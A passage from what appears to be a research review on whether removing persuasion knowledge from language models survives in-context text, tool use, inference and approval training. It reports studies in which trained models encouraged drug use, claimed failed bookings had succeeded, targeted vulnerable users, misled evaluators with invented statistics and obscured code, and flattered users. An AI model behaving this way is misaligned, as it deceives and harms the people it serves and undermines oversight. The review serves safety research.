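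When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one, although the filtered models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the same subject. The questions were designed to be easy for a model that had the abstract, so the result shows that filtered models can find and understand a statement about biology, but not that they could plan laboratory work from it. To test whether a model can apply knowledge about persuasion, researchers could give it a page on anchoring and see whether it negotiates a better price.

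Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts. It scrambles the model's internal activity in response to the text's subject, so it works whether the information comes from the model's memory or from the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other. But none of the defenses, alone or combined, withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model on hazardous documents and then supplied the abstract. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia was enough to undo circuit breaking of the model's own knowledge, so a developer would probably also have to check the protection against supplied abstracts after every routine update.

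O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search for the information directly, so the model adds little. This is reassuring for biology, where the worry is what the user might do, but less so for manipulation, where the user is often the target. For example, being able to read a sales manual doesn't help a customer who doesn't know that the same manual is in the model's context.

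### Whether a model should be able to use what it has forgotten

Several unlearning methods unintentionally disrupt reading in the same way. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) made two models forget some of the invented authors in TOFU, then asked about those authors with the correct answer in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at answering. RMU models scored lowest, with 0.00 out of 1 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.05 for the 8-billion-parameter one. One RMU model produced strings of meaningless syllables when asked about an author's childhood, even though the prompt contained the answer.

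Peng and colleagues treat this as a defect, because their examples are copyrighted books and personal records that a user may legitimately supply. They repair it by adding a term to the unlearning objective:

average of KL(p(· | x, d) ‖ p₀(· | x, d)) over the forget set.

Here x is a question, d is a passage containing the answer, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the unlearned model's predictions, p, are from the original model's, p₀. The model learns to answer as the original did when it has the passage, while the rest of the objective still suppresses the answer when it doesn't. RMU's scores with the passage rose to 0.99 and 0.97, but those without it rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. With NPO, the repair reversed some of the forgetting, as scores without the passage rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on the smaller model and from 0.14 to 0.20 on the larger.

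Developers have some choice about whether a model can use text on a topic it has forgotten. If it can, anyone can restore a persuasion technique by pasting in a chapter about it, but if it can't, it may be unable to help a user who pastes in a suspicious letter and asks whether it is a scam. Dearnaley's suggestion of supplying sensitive knowledge through retrieval only works if the model can use such text.

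### Agents that look things up

If the model can search for the chapter, the user doesn't have to paste it in. An agent is a model that works in several steps and can call tools such as web search. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a 4-billion-parameter model forget facts about famous people and, separately, about the *Harry Potter* books. They then tested it with and without tools, scoring how much of the forgotten material appeared in its answers. Lower scores are better.

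| Model | People, no tools | People, with tools | Books, no tools | Books, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 | 37.9 | 43.3 |
| After NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| After NPO and training on tool use | not listed | 47.5 | not listed | 15.8 |

The unlearned model revealed more about the famous people with tools than the original model did without tools. Tools raised the unlearned model's score by 24 points and the original model's by 17. Some of the unlearned model's gain therefore had nothing to do with unlearning, but its larger increase closed much of the gap between the two models. Unlearned models generally called tools more often when asked about a forgotten subject, presumably because they could no longer answer unaided.

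The last row of the table shows results for a model trained with reinforcement learning to fix this. The model made several attempts at each question, and a second language model scored each attempt, including the searches. On forgotten subjects, an attempt scored +1 for declining without revealing anything, −0.5 for a risky search that found nothing, and −2 for giving the answer. On other subjects, the model gained points for correct answers and lost points for needless refusals. The training greatly reduced recovery through tools, but recovery stayed above the level the model had reached without them.

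The scoring relied on a reference answer for each question, such as a celebrity's birthplace, but few questions about persuasion have one. A judge could penalize a search for "how to make customers feel guilty", but either a manipulative or a conscientious salesperson could search for "what do first-time buyers worry about".

### What a conversation tells the model

A model can learn what moves a particular person from the conversation itself, without searching for it, whereas a manual describes what moves people in general. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to compare two phone contracts and mentions that her brother teases her for overpaying. She ignores a point about network coverage but replies at once when the assistant says that most people miss this deal. The assistant can now influence her by mentioning her brother's teasing or by saying that most people miss a deal, and neither way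 of influencing her was in its training data.

Filtering these remarks out of the prompt wouldn't help, because the assistant needs them to serve her well. Someone who worries about overpaying, for example, may want the cheaper contract. Working out why the brother matters takes some general understanding of people, but any model that can comfort someone after an argument probably has enough.

### How a tactic could move from the prompt into the weights

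Knowledge in a prompt normally lasts only as long as the conversation, but approval training can make some of it permanent. The reinforcement learning algorithm that Chen, Liu and colleagues used, group relative policy optimization, samples several replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Reply i gets the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

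Suppose the model has retrieved a page on scarcity, the tactic of making something seem about to run out, and writes four replies to a customer. Raters give them 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Each reply's score is its rating minus the mean (0.5), divided by the standard deviation (about 0.25), so the first reply scores about +1.6 and the last about −1.2. Training makes replies with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If only the first reply warned of low stock, warnings like it become more likely.

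The update directly raises the probability of that reply after that customer's message and that page, but the model uses the same weights when it has no page to read. If raters reward urgency across thousands of conversations, with many different pages and sometimes none, the successful replies have urgency in common, and the model may begin to use it without any prompting.

A developer could cause this more directly by saving highly rated replies and fine-tuning the next model on them without the retrieved pages. The training would minimize −log p(reply | customer's message), so the next model would have to produce from its weights what the earlier model had taken from the pages. Tang and Khanna used a similar kind of distillation for a good purpose, training models to give under social pressure the answers they had written without it.

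No experiment described so far has tested whether a persuasion tactic moves from retrieved text into the weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues did find that rewarding whole attempts changes both how often a model searches and what it tells the user. They used rewards to discourage searching, and raters who liked the results of searching could encourage it in the same way.

### Working out a fact from the facts that remain

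A model can also rebuild removed knowledge from training text that the developer kept. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" if the removed fact still follows logically from other facts the model knows. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but remembers who their parents are.

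They looked for chains of facts that support a removed one. A chain fails if any of its facts is missing, so they define its strength as that of its weakest link:

C(P) = the smallest u(t) among the facts t in chain P,

where u(t) is the model's confidence in a fact. A developer can therefore break a chain by removing a single fact from it. Their method searches for the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that breaks every chain it has found, which mathematicians call a minimum cut.

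In one experiment, researchers used negative preference optimization with a retain set to remove 100 facts about *Harry Potter* from a 31-billion-parameter model. They scored how much the chains of supporting facts had weakened, from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning weaker chains. Removing only the target facts gave a score of 0.39. Removing every supporting fact gave almost 1.00, but the model kept its original answers to only 20% of questions about neighboring facts, down from 93%. Using the minimum cut gave 0.58 and left 84% of the neighboring answers unchanged. When the researchers used gradient ascent to remove every supporting fact, the model lost all its neighboring knowledge and scored zero on a reasoning test.

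The task also gets harder as the list of target facts grows. On another model, the average score fell from 0.99 with 50 facts to 0.73 with 200. The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a removal as successful only if the knowledge stays inaccessible through several routes of reasoning and after deliberate attempts to recover it.

Persuasion would be a difficult case for this method. A family tree has definite links, and few other subjects depend on who Ron's father is. Loss aversion follows loosely from the everyday observation that people hate to give things up. A model also needs that observation to understand insurance, divorce and young children, so there may be no way to block the inference without substantial damage to other knowledge.

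### Inferring a rule that no document states

Persuasion knowledge may return even if it doesn't follow from stated facts. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model could infer censored information from hints scattered across its training documents. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model generalizes from many examples, none of which is in the prompt when it answers.

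In their main experiment, they gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short examples, about 5,000 per city, each giving the distance or direction to another place, usually a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. They added random errors of up to 200 kilometers to the distances. No example named the hidden city or its country. When they asked which city a code name stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred to answer other questions. When they asked it to choose a common local food from five options, it gave the right one a probability of 57%, although the wrong options came from neighboring countries.

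The model seems to have made the inference during training, because putting up to 200 of the same examples in the prompt of an untrained model didn't work. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

But the ability was unreliable. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when given distances to nearby Turkish cities, because it was strongly biased toward famous places. In another task, the training examples came from two unnamed functions, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3". The models learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly, though better than a baseline, at picking the two functions from a list of five.

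Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. However, today's models are far more capable.

Later studies found that models can also infer their own tendencies. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models fine-tuned to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with the city experiment because in both cases the model finds a pattern common to many training examples.

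In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found a similar effect on political views. They trained GPT-4.1 on right-leaning or left-leaning answers about economics, and its views shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. The training text was factually defensible and passed moderation, so a filter looking for harmful documents would not have caught it. But the training changed the model's disposition, and this doesn't show that a model can acquire a skill in the same way.

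### What a model could learn from novels and negotiations

The city experiment is an imperfect analogy for persuasion because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to connect it with a code name. A model trained without the research on biases would have no existing knowledge of loss aversion to connect with anything. The task with unnamed functions is a closer match, and in that task the models were much better at using the pattern than at identifying it. This would be a serious limitation if the removed knowledge were a fact about a pathogen, but it matters less for persuasion, which depends on using the pattern.

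Ordinary pretraining gives a model a reason to learn such patterns. Suppose a negotiation transcript begins with an opening offer a and ends at a price s. When the model reaches the final price, its loss is

−log p(s | a, the rest of the conversation).

If high opening offers tend to precede high final prices, the model can reduce its loss by letting its prediction of the final price, s, depend on the opening offer, a. It then has something that works like knowledge of anchoring, although no document has mentioned the effect. Similarly, product reviews show that customers complain more about a feature they have lost than they praise one they have gained. Novels and online arguments show which appeals people give in to and which they resent.

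A filter that removed only the research literature would leave all this text in place, even if its labels were perfect. Skladany concedes that a model might learn people's weaknesses from the way they communicate, and that concern therefore applies to pretraining too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors, so it may work better against the psychology of judgment than against a behavior such as opening with a high price.

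### Why scattered examples might teach less

Still, a model may learn much less from transcripts than from research. Sellers with better goods open higher and also get higher prices, so a transcript mixes the effect of the opening offer with the effect of the goods. More transcripts of the same kind don't separate the two effects. Psychologists separate them by assigning the opening offer at random. A model that has read only transcripts may know that high offers and high prices go together without knowing how much a seller gains by opening higher.

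Small effects are also hard to detect. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on single flips of coins that were biased 70% or 80% towards one side. Telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked which bias a coin had, all the models favored 80%, although those trained on the 80% coins favored it more strongly. A sales tactic that raises the rate of agreement from 70% to 80% presents the same statistical problem, and the conversations also differ in hundreds of other ways.

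The confusion of Ankara with Istanbul suggests a further weakness. With little evidence, a model may fall back on what most people believe, for example that customers always like more choice. It may then miss a finding that a manual would state directly, such as that too many options can put customers off.

These are good reasons to expect the research literature to add something, but approval training could partly make up for its absence. When the training algorithm compares several replies to the same message, the customer and the product stay the same and only the reply changes, which makes the comparison much closer to a psychologist's experiment than a collection of transcripts is.

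### An experiment that would decide

The most direct test would be to pretrain three models: one on the full dataset, one without research and manuals on influence, and one without an equal amount of similar text on other subjects. Researchers would then measure how well each model changes people's minds. If the second model persuaded people as well as the third, the related text left in its training data would have been enough to teach the skill.

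A cheaper version could use the method of the city experiment with an invented weakness, so that the model can't already know about it. Suppose simulated shoppers accept 70% of offers, but 80% if the seller has mentioned a river. One copy of a model trains on transcripts that show this pattern without comment. A second trains on a manual that states the rule, with the same number of tokens, and a third on transcripts in which rivers make no difference. The researchers then tell all three to sell as much as they can to new shoppers, and count how often each one mentions a river. They could repeat the test with transcripts in which sellers mention rivers mainly when the offer is good, to see whether the model can distinguish the effect of mentioning a river from the effect of a good offer.

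If the first copy used rivers about as often as the second, and the third rarely did, removing the research on human biases might remove little more than its vocabulary. If only the second copy used rivers, Skladany's ban would probably remove a real part of the skill, though it could return if someone put the manual in the prompt.

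## What training on human approval does after removal

Training on human approval can teach a model to persuade people without showing it any text about persuasion. This only requires that the model occasionally produce persuasive responses and that raters approve of them.

Suppose a developer has filtered the research on loss aversion out of a model's training data. When a customer asks whether to buy a five-year warranty for a washing machine, the model usually compares the price with the likely cost of repairs. But its replies vary by chance, and one in 2,000 adds that people who turn the warranty down usually regret it. Neither the model nor the rater has evidence for this, but the rater finds the reply more helpful than the alternatives. The reward model learns to score such replies higher, and the training algorithm makes them more likely. The model then produces more of them, so they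 are rewarded more often. Eventually it routinely plays on customers' fear of loss, even if it still can't explain what loss aversion is.

### How far a rare tactic can spread

Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from where it started. Approval training then maximizes

average reward − k · KL(p ‖ p₀),

where p stands for the probabilities the trained model gives to its possible replies, p₀ for those of the starting model, KL for the distance between the two, and k for the strength of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the known solution to this problem. With unlimited training, each reply y ends up with the probability

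p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / k) / Z,

where r(y) is its reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that all replies using a certain tactic earn the same reward, and all other replies earn the same lower one. Adding up the probabilities for each kind of reply and dividing one total by the other gets rid of Z and leaves

new odds = old odds × exp(reward advantage ÷ k).

The odds are the chance that the model uses the tactic divided by the chance that it doesn't. If it starts by using the tactic 5% of the time, the odds are about 0.053. If the reward advantage is five times the penalty strength, training multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148. This raises the odds to 7.8, so the model uses the tactic 89% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other starting rates and other ratios of reward advantage to penalty strength.

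| Use before training | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.05% | 0.14% | 7% | 92% |
| 0.0005% | 0.0014% | 0.07% | 10% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cutting the tactic's rate from 5% to 0.05% makes a large difference at a ratio of 5 but very little at a ratio of 10. The cut lowers the odds of the tactic about 105-fold, and raising the ratio by about 4.7 cancels it. Each further tenfold cut in the odds offsets an increase of only 2.3 in the ratio. Removal can therefore hold up well against weak approval training, but it would have to be extremely thorough to hold up against strong approval training.

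Shapira and colleagues write that amplification effectively disappears when the starting model almost never shows the behavior. Under their formula, this is true only if the ratio is modest. A language model also gives nearly any sentence a nonzero probability, so the bottom row of the table hardly ever strictly applies.

### When removal only delays the return

The formula gives the end point of unlimited training, but real training can reinforce a tactic only if the model happens to use it. Suppose the algorithm compares eight replies to each message. If the model uses a tactic in 5% of replies, the tactic will appear in at least one of the eight for about a third of messages. At 0.05%, it will appear for one message in 250, and the algorithm will have nothing to reinforce for the other 249. In a run of a million replies, the rarer tactic would still appear about 500 times even if its rate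 didn't grow, whereas one at 0.0005% would appear about five times. A thorough removal might therefore last through a short training run but not through the longer training of a popular product.

The model's initial skill also affects how fast reinforcement learning works. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), reinforcement learning combines skills the model learned earlier, and the time this takes falls exponentially with how well the model learned them.

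Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much a model must see of a setting in pretraining before reinforcement learning can extend its skills there. They trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems. The pretraining data included problems of up to 20 steps in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-step problems in another, such as a school. The researchers varied the share of problems from the second setting, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of every length in both. The models failed to carry their skill over to the second setting when it made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded, even on the longest problems, when it made up 1%.

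If persuasive conversation made up 10% of a model's training text, a filter that caught 90% of it would leave about 1%, and one that caught 99% would leave about 0.1%. That difference could decide whether approval training works. But these thresholds come from arithmetic and from models with 100 million parameters, and they may be quite different for persuasion. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also suggests that reinforcement learning needs less pretraining than researchers tend to assume, since it improved a model's school-level math after only 4 billion tokens.

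A developer could supply the missing exposure by accident. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests choosing the training data that come just before reinforcement learning so that they establish the skills it can then strengthen. Fine-tuning on recorded sales calls would do the same for persuasion. Tang and Khanna needed only ten deceptive examples to bring back false agreement, although further training on honest answers restored almost none of it. If a little fine-tuning on sales calls raised a tactic's rate from 0.05% to 5%, approval training at a ratio of 5 would then raise it to 89% instead of 7%. A developer who tested the fine-tuning and the approval training separately would see rates of 5% and 7%, and would have no warning that together they produce 89%.

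Repeated updates could add up in a similar way. Suppose each update has a ratio of only 2, but penalizes the model for moving away from the previous version instead of the original. A tactic that starts at 0.05% would reach 0.4%, 2.7%, 17%, 60% and 92% over five successive updates. OpenAI describes its regular updates to GPT-4o as starting from a pretrained model, which would stop tactics from building up in the weights. However, that model first learns from ideal responses, some of which come from existing models. If an existing model has learned to play on people's fears, its responses could pass the habit on.

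### Which way raters push

The calculation so far assumes that raters like the tactic. If they prefer an honest reply, the tactic's reward advantage is negative and, by the same formula, training makes the tactic rarer than it was just after removal.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor false agreement. They used questions where the user had either added a mistaken guess or challenged a correct answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the researchers scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement with false beliefs on those questions and reduced it on the others. So on most of the questions, approval training would have reinforced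 a removal of sycophancy.

That majority may shrink when users rate the replies. A user who holds a false belief is likely to mark down a reply that corrects it, while a paid rater may know the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models trained on users' ratings become more sycophantic, but they haven't tested this.

The researchers also propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the simple case above, the smallest amount that stops the increase equals the reward advantage. Recognizing the replies that deserve the penalty is difficult because agreement can be implicit, and the researchers warn that training would exploit the detector's mistakes. This would be a serious weakness if the penalty were applied to persuasion, because existing classifiers are poor at recognizing techniques such as sowing doubt.

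### Misled raters and vulnerable users

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether approval training makes models better at misleading people. Their models had about 7 billion parameters and were weak by today's standards. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

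The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two models. In the programming task, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest tests. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' judgments a lot.

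| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Before this training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and used convincing invented statistics and carefully chosen quotations. The programming model's code became harder to read, and its faulty programs passed the evaluators' tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

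The programming result matters most for removal. The model learned to write code whose faults students overlooked, even though the reward made no reference to people or their weaknesses, and a filter for behavioral economics wouldn't remove a collection of programs. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious bugs in the experiment, so its figures don't reliably measure the strength of the effect, and the case needs other evidence.

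Carroll and Marcus Williams led another of the early experiments, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot that acted as a therapist. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The other settings covered advice on risky choices and questions about politics.

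The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been safety-trained and at first behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the cases about risky choices. The researchers did not steer it towards manipulation and relied on the natural variation in its replies. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and leaving out the dangers of harmful choices. Its good behavior at the start therefore gave little protection, as the formula predicts when the reward advantage is large.

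The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy setting vulnerable, meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and to give harmful encouragement only to them. Because the odds formula applies to each message separately, we can use it to roughly estimate the effect on each group. Suppose the ratio is +5 for the vulnerable 2% and −5 for everyone else, and the model initially uses the tactic on 5% of each group. After training, it would use the tactic on 89% of vulnerable users and about 0.04% of the others. Its overall rate would fall from 5% to 1.8%, so an average over all users would show an improvement.

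When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, discard harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harmful behavior but didn't reliably prevent it. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination.

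A developer who removed persuasion knowledge might see the same substitution. Blocking one tactic leaves the reward in place, so training shifts the model to another tactic that it can produce and the filter can't detect.

The users in this study were simulated, and the researchers had told the vulnerable ones to be easy to convince. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how common such people are or how often they give a thumbs-up to bad advice. It shows that a model can learn through training to identify them if they exist and the conversation reveals their vulnerability. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them, so it can only learn what works on raters in general.

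### Approval in products and markets

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 provides a case involving real users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a longer account, it explained that a response's score combines several signals, covering whether the response is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals therefore determine how much extra reward a response earns for flattery.

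A modest change in the weights could have a large effect. Suppose the original mix made flattery worse than an honest reply, with a ratio of −2, and the thumbs-up signal raised the ratio to +2. A model that flattered people 5% of the time before training would do so 0.7% of the time under the original mix and 28% under the new one. These numbers are invented, but they fit OpenAI's explanation that the update weakened its main reward signal.

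The small trial before release could hardly have caught the problem, because OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the reward. A model that had learned to win approval would score well. OpenAI also found that the chatbot's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Memory gives a model the kind of personal information that Williams and colleagues' model used to identify vulnerable users.

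El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when companies and campaigns train models to win over an audience. They had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news, and told the models to stay truthful. Twenty simulated people, each with a different personality, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the winners.

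Most of the models became more successful and less honest. On social media, one trained version of Alibaba's Qwen model beat the original model 57.5% of the time, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Meta's Llama model also won more often, but its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so winning approval doesn't always require more dishonesty. In sales, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose only slightly, from 2.3% to 2.6%.

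One of the study's training methods raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while the other raised sales by 5.9% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The study's best-known comparison combines the 6.3% sales gain from the first method with the 14.0% rise in deception from the second. Real people preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

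One of the methods also trained the models to predict what audience members had thought about each message, such as which part of a sales pitch they found convincing. On average, it worked slightly better than fine-tuning on the winning messages alone. A company that collects written comments from its raters could train its model on them in the same way. The model would then be learning from new text about what persuades people, long after the pretraining data was filtered.

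### Rewarding persuasion itself

In the experiments described so far, persuasion was a side effect of seeking approval or sales. Other researchers have made persuasion the goal. The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed political issues with language models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

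The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. For two open-weight Llama models, this moved opinions by a further 2.32 points on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the gain was about 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models' replies varied less, so the reward model had less to choose from.

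Selection doesn't change the persuader's weights, so it shows which of the model's existing behaviors a reward can bring out, not what training could add. It can also only choose from replies the model writes. If the model uses a tactic in 5% of its replies, the tactic appears at least once among 12 replies in 46% of turns. At a rate of 0.05%, it appears in only 0.6% of turns. Removal could therefore work better against selection than against training, which makes a tactic more common as training continues. However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o with all its knowledge of people intact. If a developer removed persuasion knowledge from the main model but not from the reward model, the reward model could still recognize a persuasive reply.

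Hackenburg and colleagues' findings on how the models persuaded people also pose a problem for Skladany's ban. The most effective instruction was to offer plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. The simple instruction outperformed moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, a technique campaigners developed for doorstep conversations. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

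Choosing replies with the reward model increased the number of claims and made slightly more of them false. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. A filter for behavioral economics would not stop a model from learning to persuade by making more claims. However, the study was about political opinions, and a shopper comparing prices may be more susceptible to an anchor or a decoy.

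Ordinary product updates may increase persuasiveness more than deliberate training for persuasion does. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training. OpenAI's methods aren't public, and approval training may explain only part of the difference.

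In two studies with simulated listeners, researchers did change the persuader's weights. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, used models with 3 billion parameters and another language model as the listener, who began by opposing a claim. After each exchange, the listener's agreement S was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If it rose to S′, the persuader earned

(S′ − S) / (1 − S),

the share of the remaining distance it had covered.

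Reinforcement learning raised a Qwen persuader's effect on the listener it trained with from 8.4 to 14.7 percentage points. Its effect on a Llama listener that it hadn't trained with rose from 5.4 to 12.9 points, but its effect on Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 21.5 to 16.2. The persuader had evidently learned, in part, what works on particular listeners. A second persuader, based on Llama, improved with all three listeners.

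Han and colleagues also gave the persuader a list of the listener's likely objections and an estimate of how strongly the listener held each one. This information did not help the original Qwen model, whose effect went from 8.4 to 8.2 points. With reinforcement learning, the model learned to use the information, and its effect rose to 19.2 points. It made concessions, looked for common ground and answered objections in advance more often than before, and it relied less on emotional language.

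Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also trained a persuader with 3 billion parameters. Over three rounds of conversation, its average effect on a seven-point scale rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and it also improved with two other listeners. They set the penalty strength to 0.001. A reward advantage of 0.01 is ten times that, enough to raise a tactic's frequency from 0.05% to 92% if training went on indefinitely. The actual gain was small, so the length of training and the model's limited ability probably limited it more than the penalty did.

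Training models to imitate persuasive conversations worked much less well than training them with reward in these studies. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations and found no clear gain. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on successful conversations, and the average effect rose by less than one point. These models had already been trained on a great deal of persuasive writing, so a few thousand more examples may have added little, and a model trained on data with such writing filtered out might learn more from them.

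### The experiment that is missing

None of these models had lost any persuasion knowledge before training, so the experiments show that feedback can build or draw out the skill, but not that it can restore the skill after removal. No published study appears to have removed persuasion knowledge from a model and then trained it on approval. The nearest work uses reinforcement learning for the removal itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) builds on a method that scores a model's responses by whether they contain the information being removed, and tries to make that reward more informative.

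If reinforcement learning mainly draws out what a model absorbed in pretraining, a model without knowledge of persuasion should gain much less from the same feedback, and removing that knowledge would help considerably. If feedback builds the skill from general ability with language, removal would make little difference. Zhang and colleagues found both effects in arithmetic. Reinforcement learning only made the model more reliable at what it could already do on problems like those from pretraining, but it produced new ability on slightly harder problems, which the model could solve in a few of its many attempts.

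Whether approval training brings a tactic back probably depends on the tactic. Any model able to argue will fairly often concede a point, answer an objection early or add more facts, so approval training would have plenty to reinforce even after a strict filter. Sounding certain and agreeing with the user are at least as common. To use a decoy, however, the model would have to invent a third option, make it slightly worse than the one it is promoting, and present the two together. A model that had never been trained on the idea might do this by accident, but extremely rarely. Removal is most likely to work on tactics of this kind, which are also the ones with names that a keyword filter can find.

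## Testing whether a removal holds, and choosing when to remove

When a company claims to have removed a model's skill at manipulation, an auditor should ask which version the company tested and what training came afterwards, because a removal that looks complete just before approval training could look useless a month later. The company could remove the skill before approval training, after it, or again with every update, and each of these options fails in a different way.

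### Before approval training

Removing persuasion knowledge early leaves approval training less to reinforce, and a good filter leaves no hidden copy in the weights. But if approval training multiplies the few cases that remain, the model's use of the tactic would stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply, and a test during the flat period would miss the problem.

Tests run before fine-tuning can also rank models in the wrong order. *Alignment Pretraining* tested models with 6.9 billion parameters on invented scenarios, each offering a choice between a well-behaved and a misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained without discussion of AI and 51% for one trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI. After all three had the same fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained on the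 extra stories chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

The best moment to intervene within pretraining may also depend on the test. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on safe text and added the refusal dialogues and rewritten harmful text that Maini and colleagues had used, starting at different points in pretraining. With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when this material was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through, and least safe when it was never added. When generation used a method that discards continuations likely to turn harmful, adding the material from the start worked best. The study concerned harmful requests, so developers can't use it to decide when to filter persuasion.

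### After approval training

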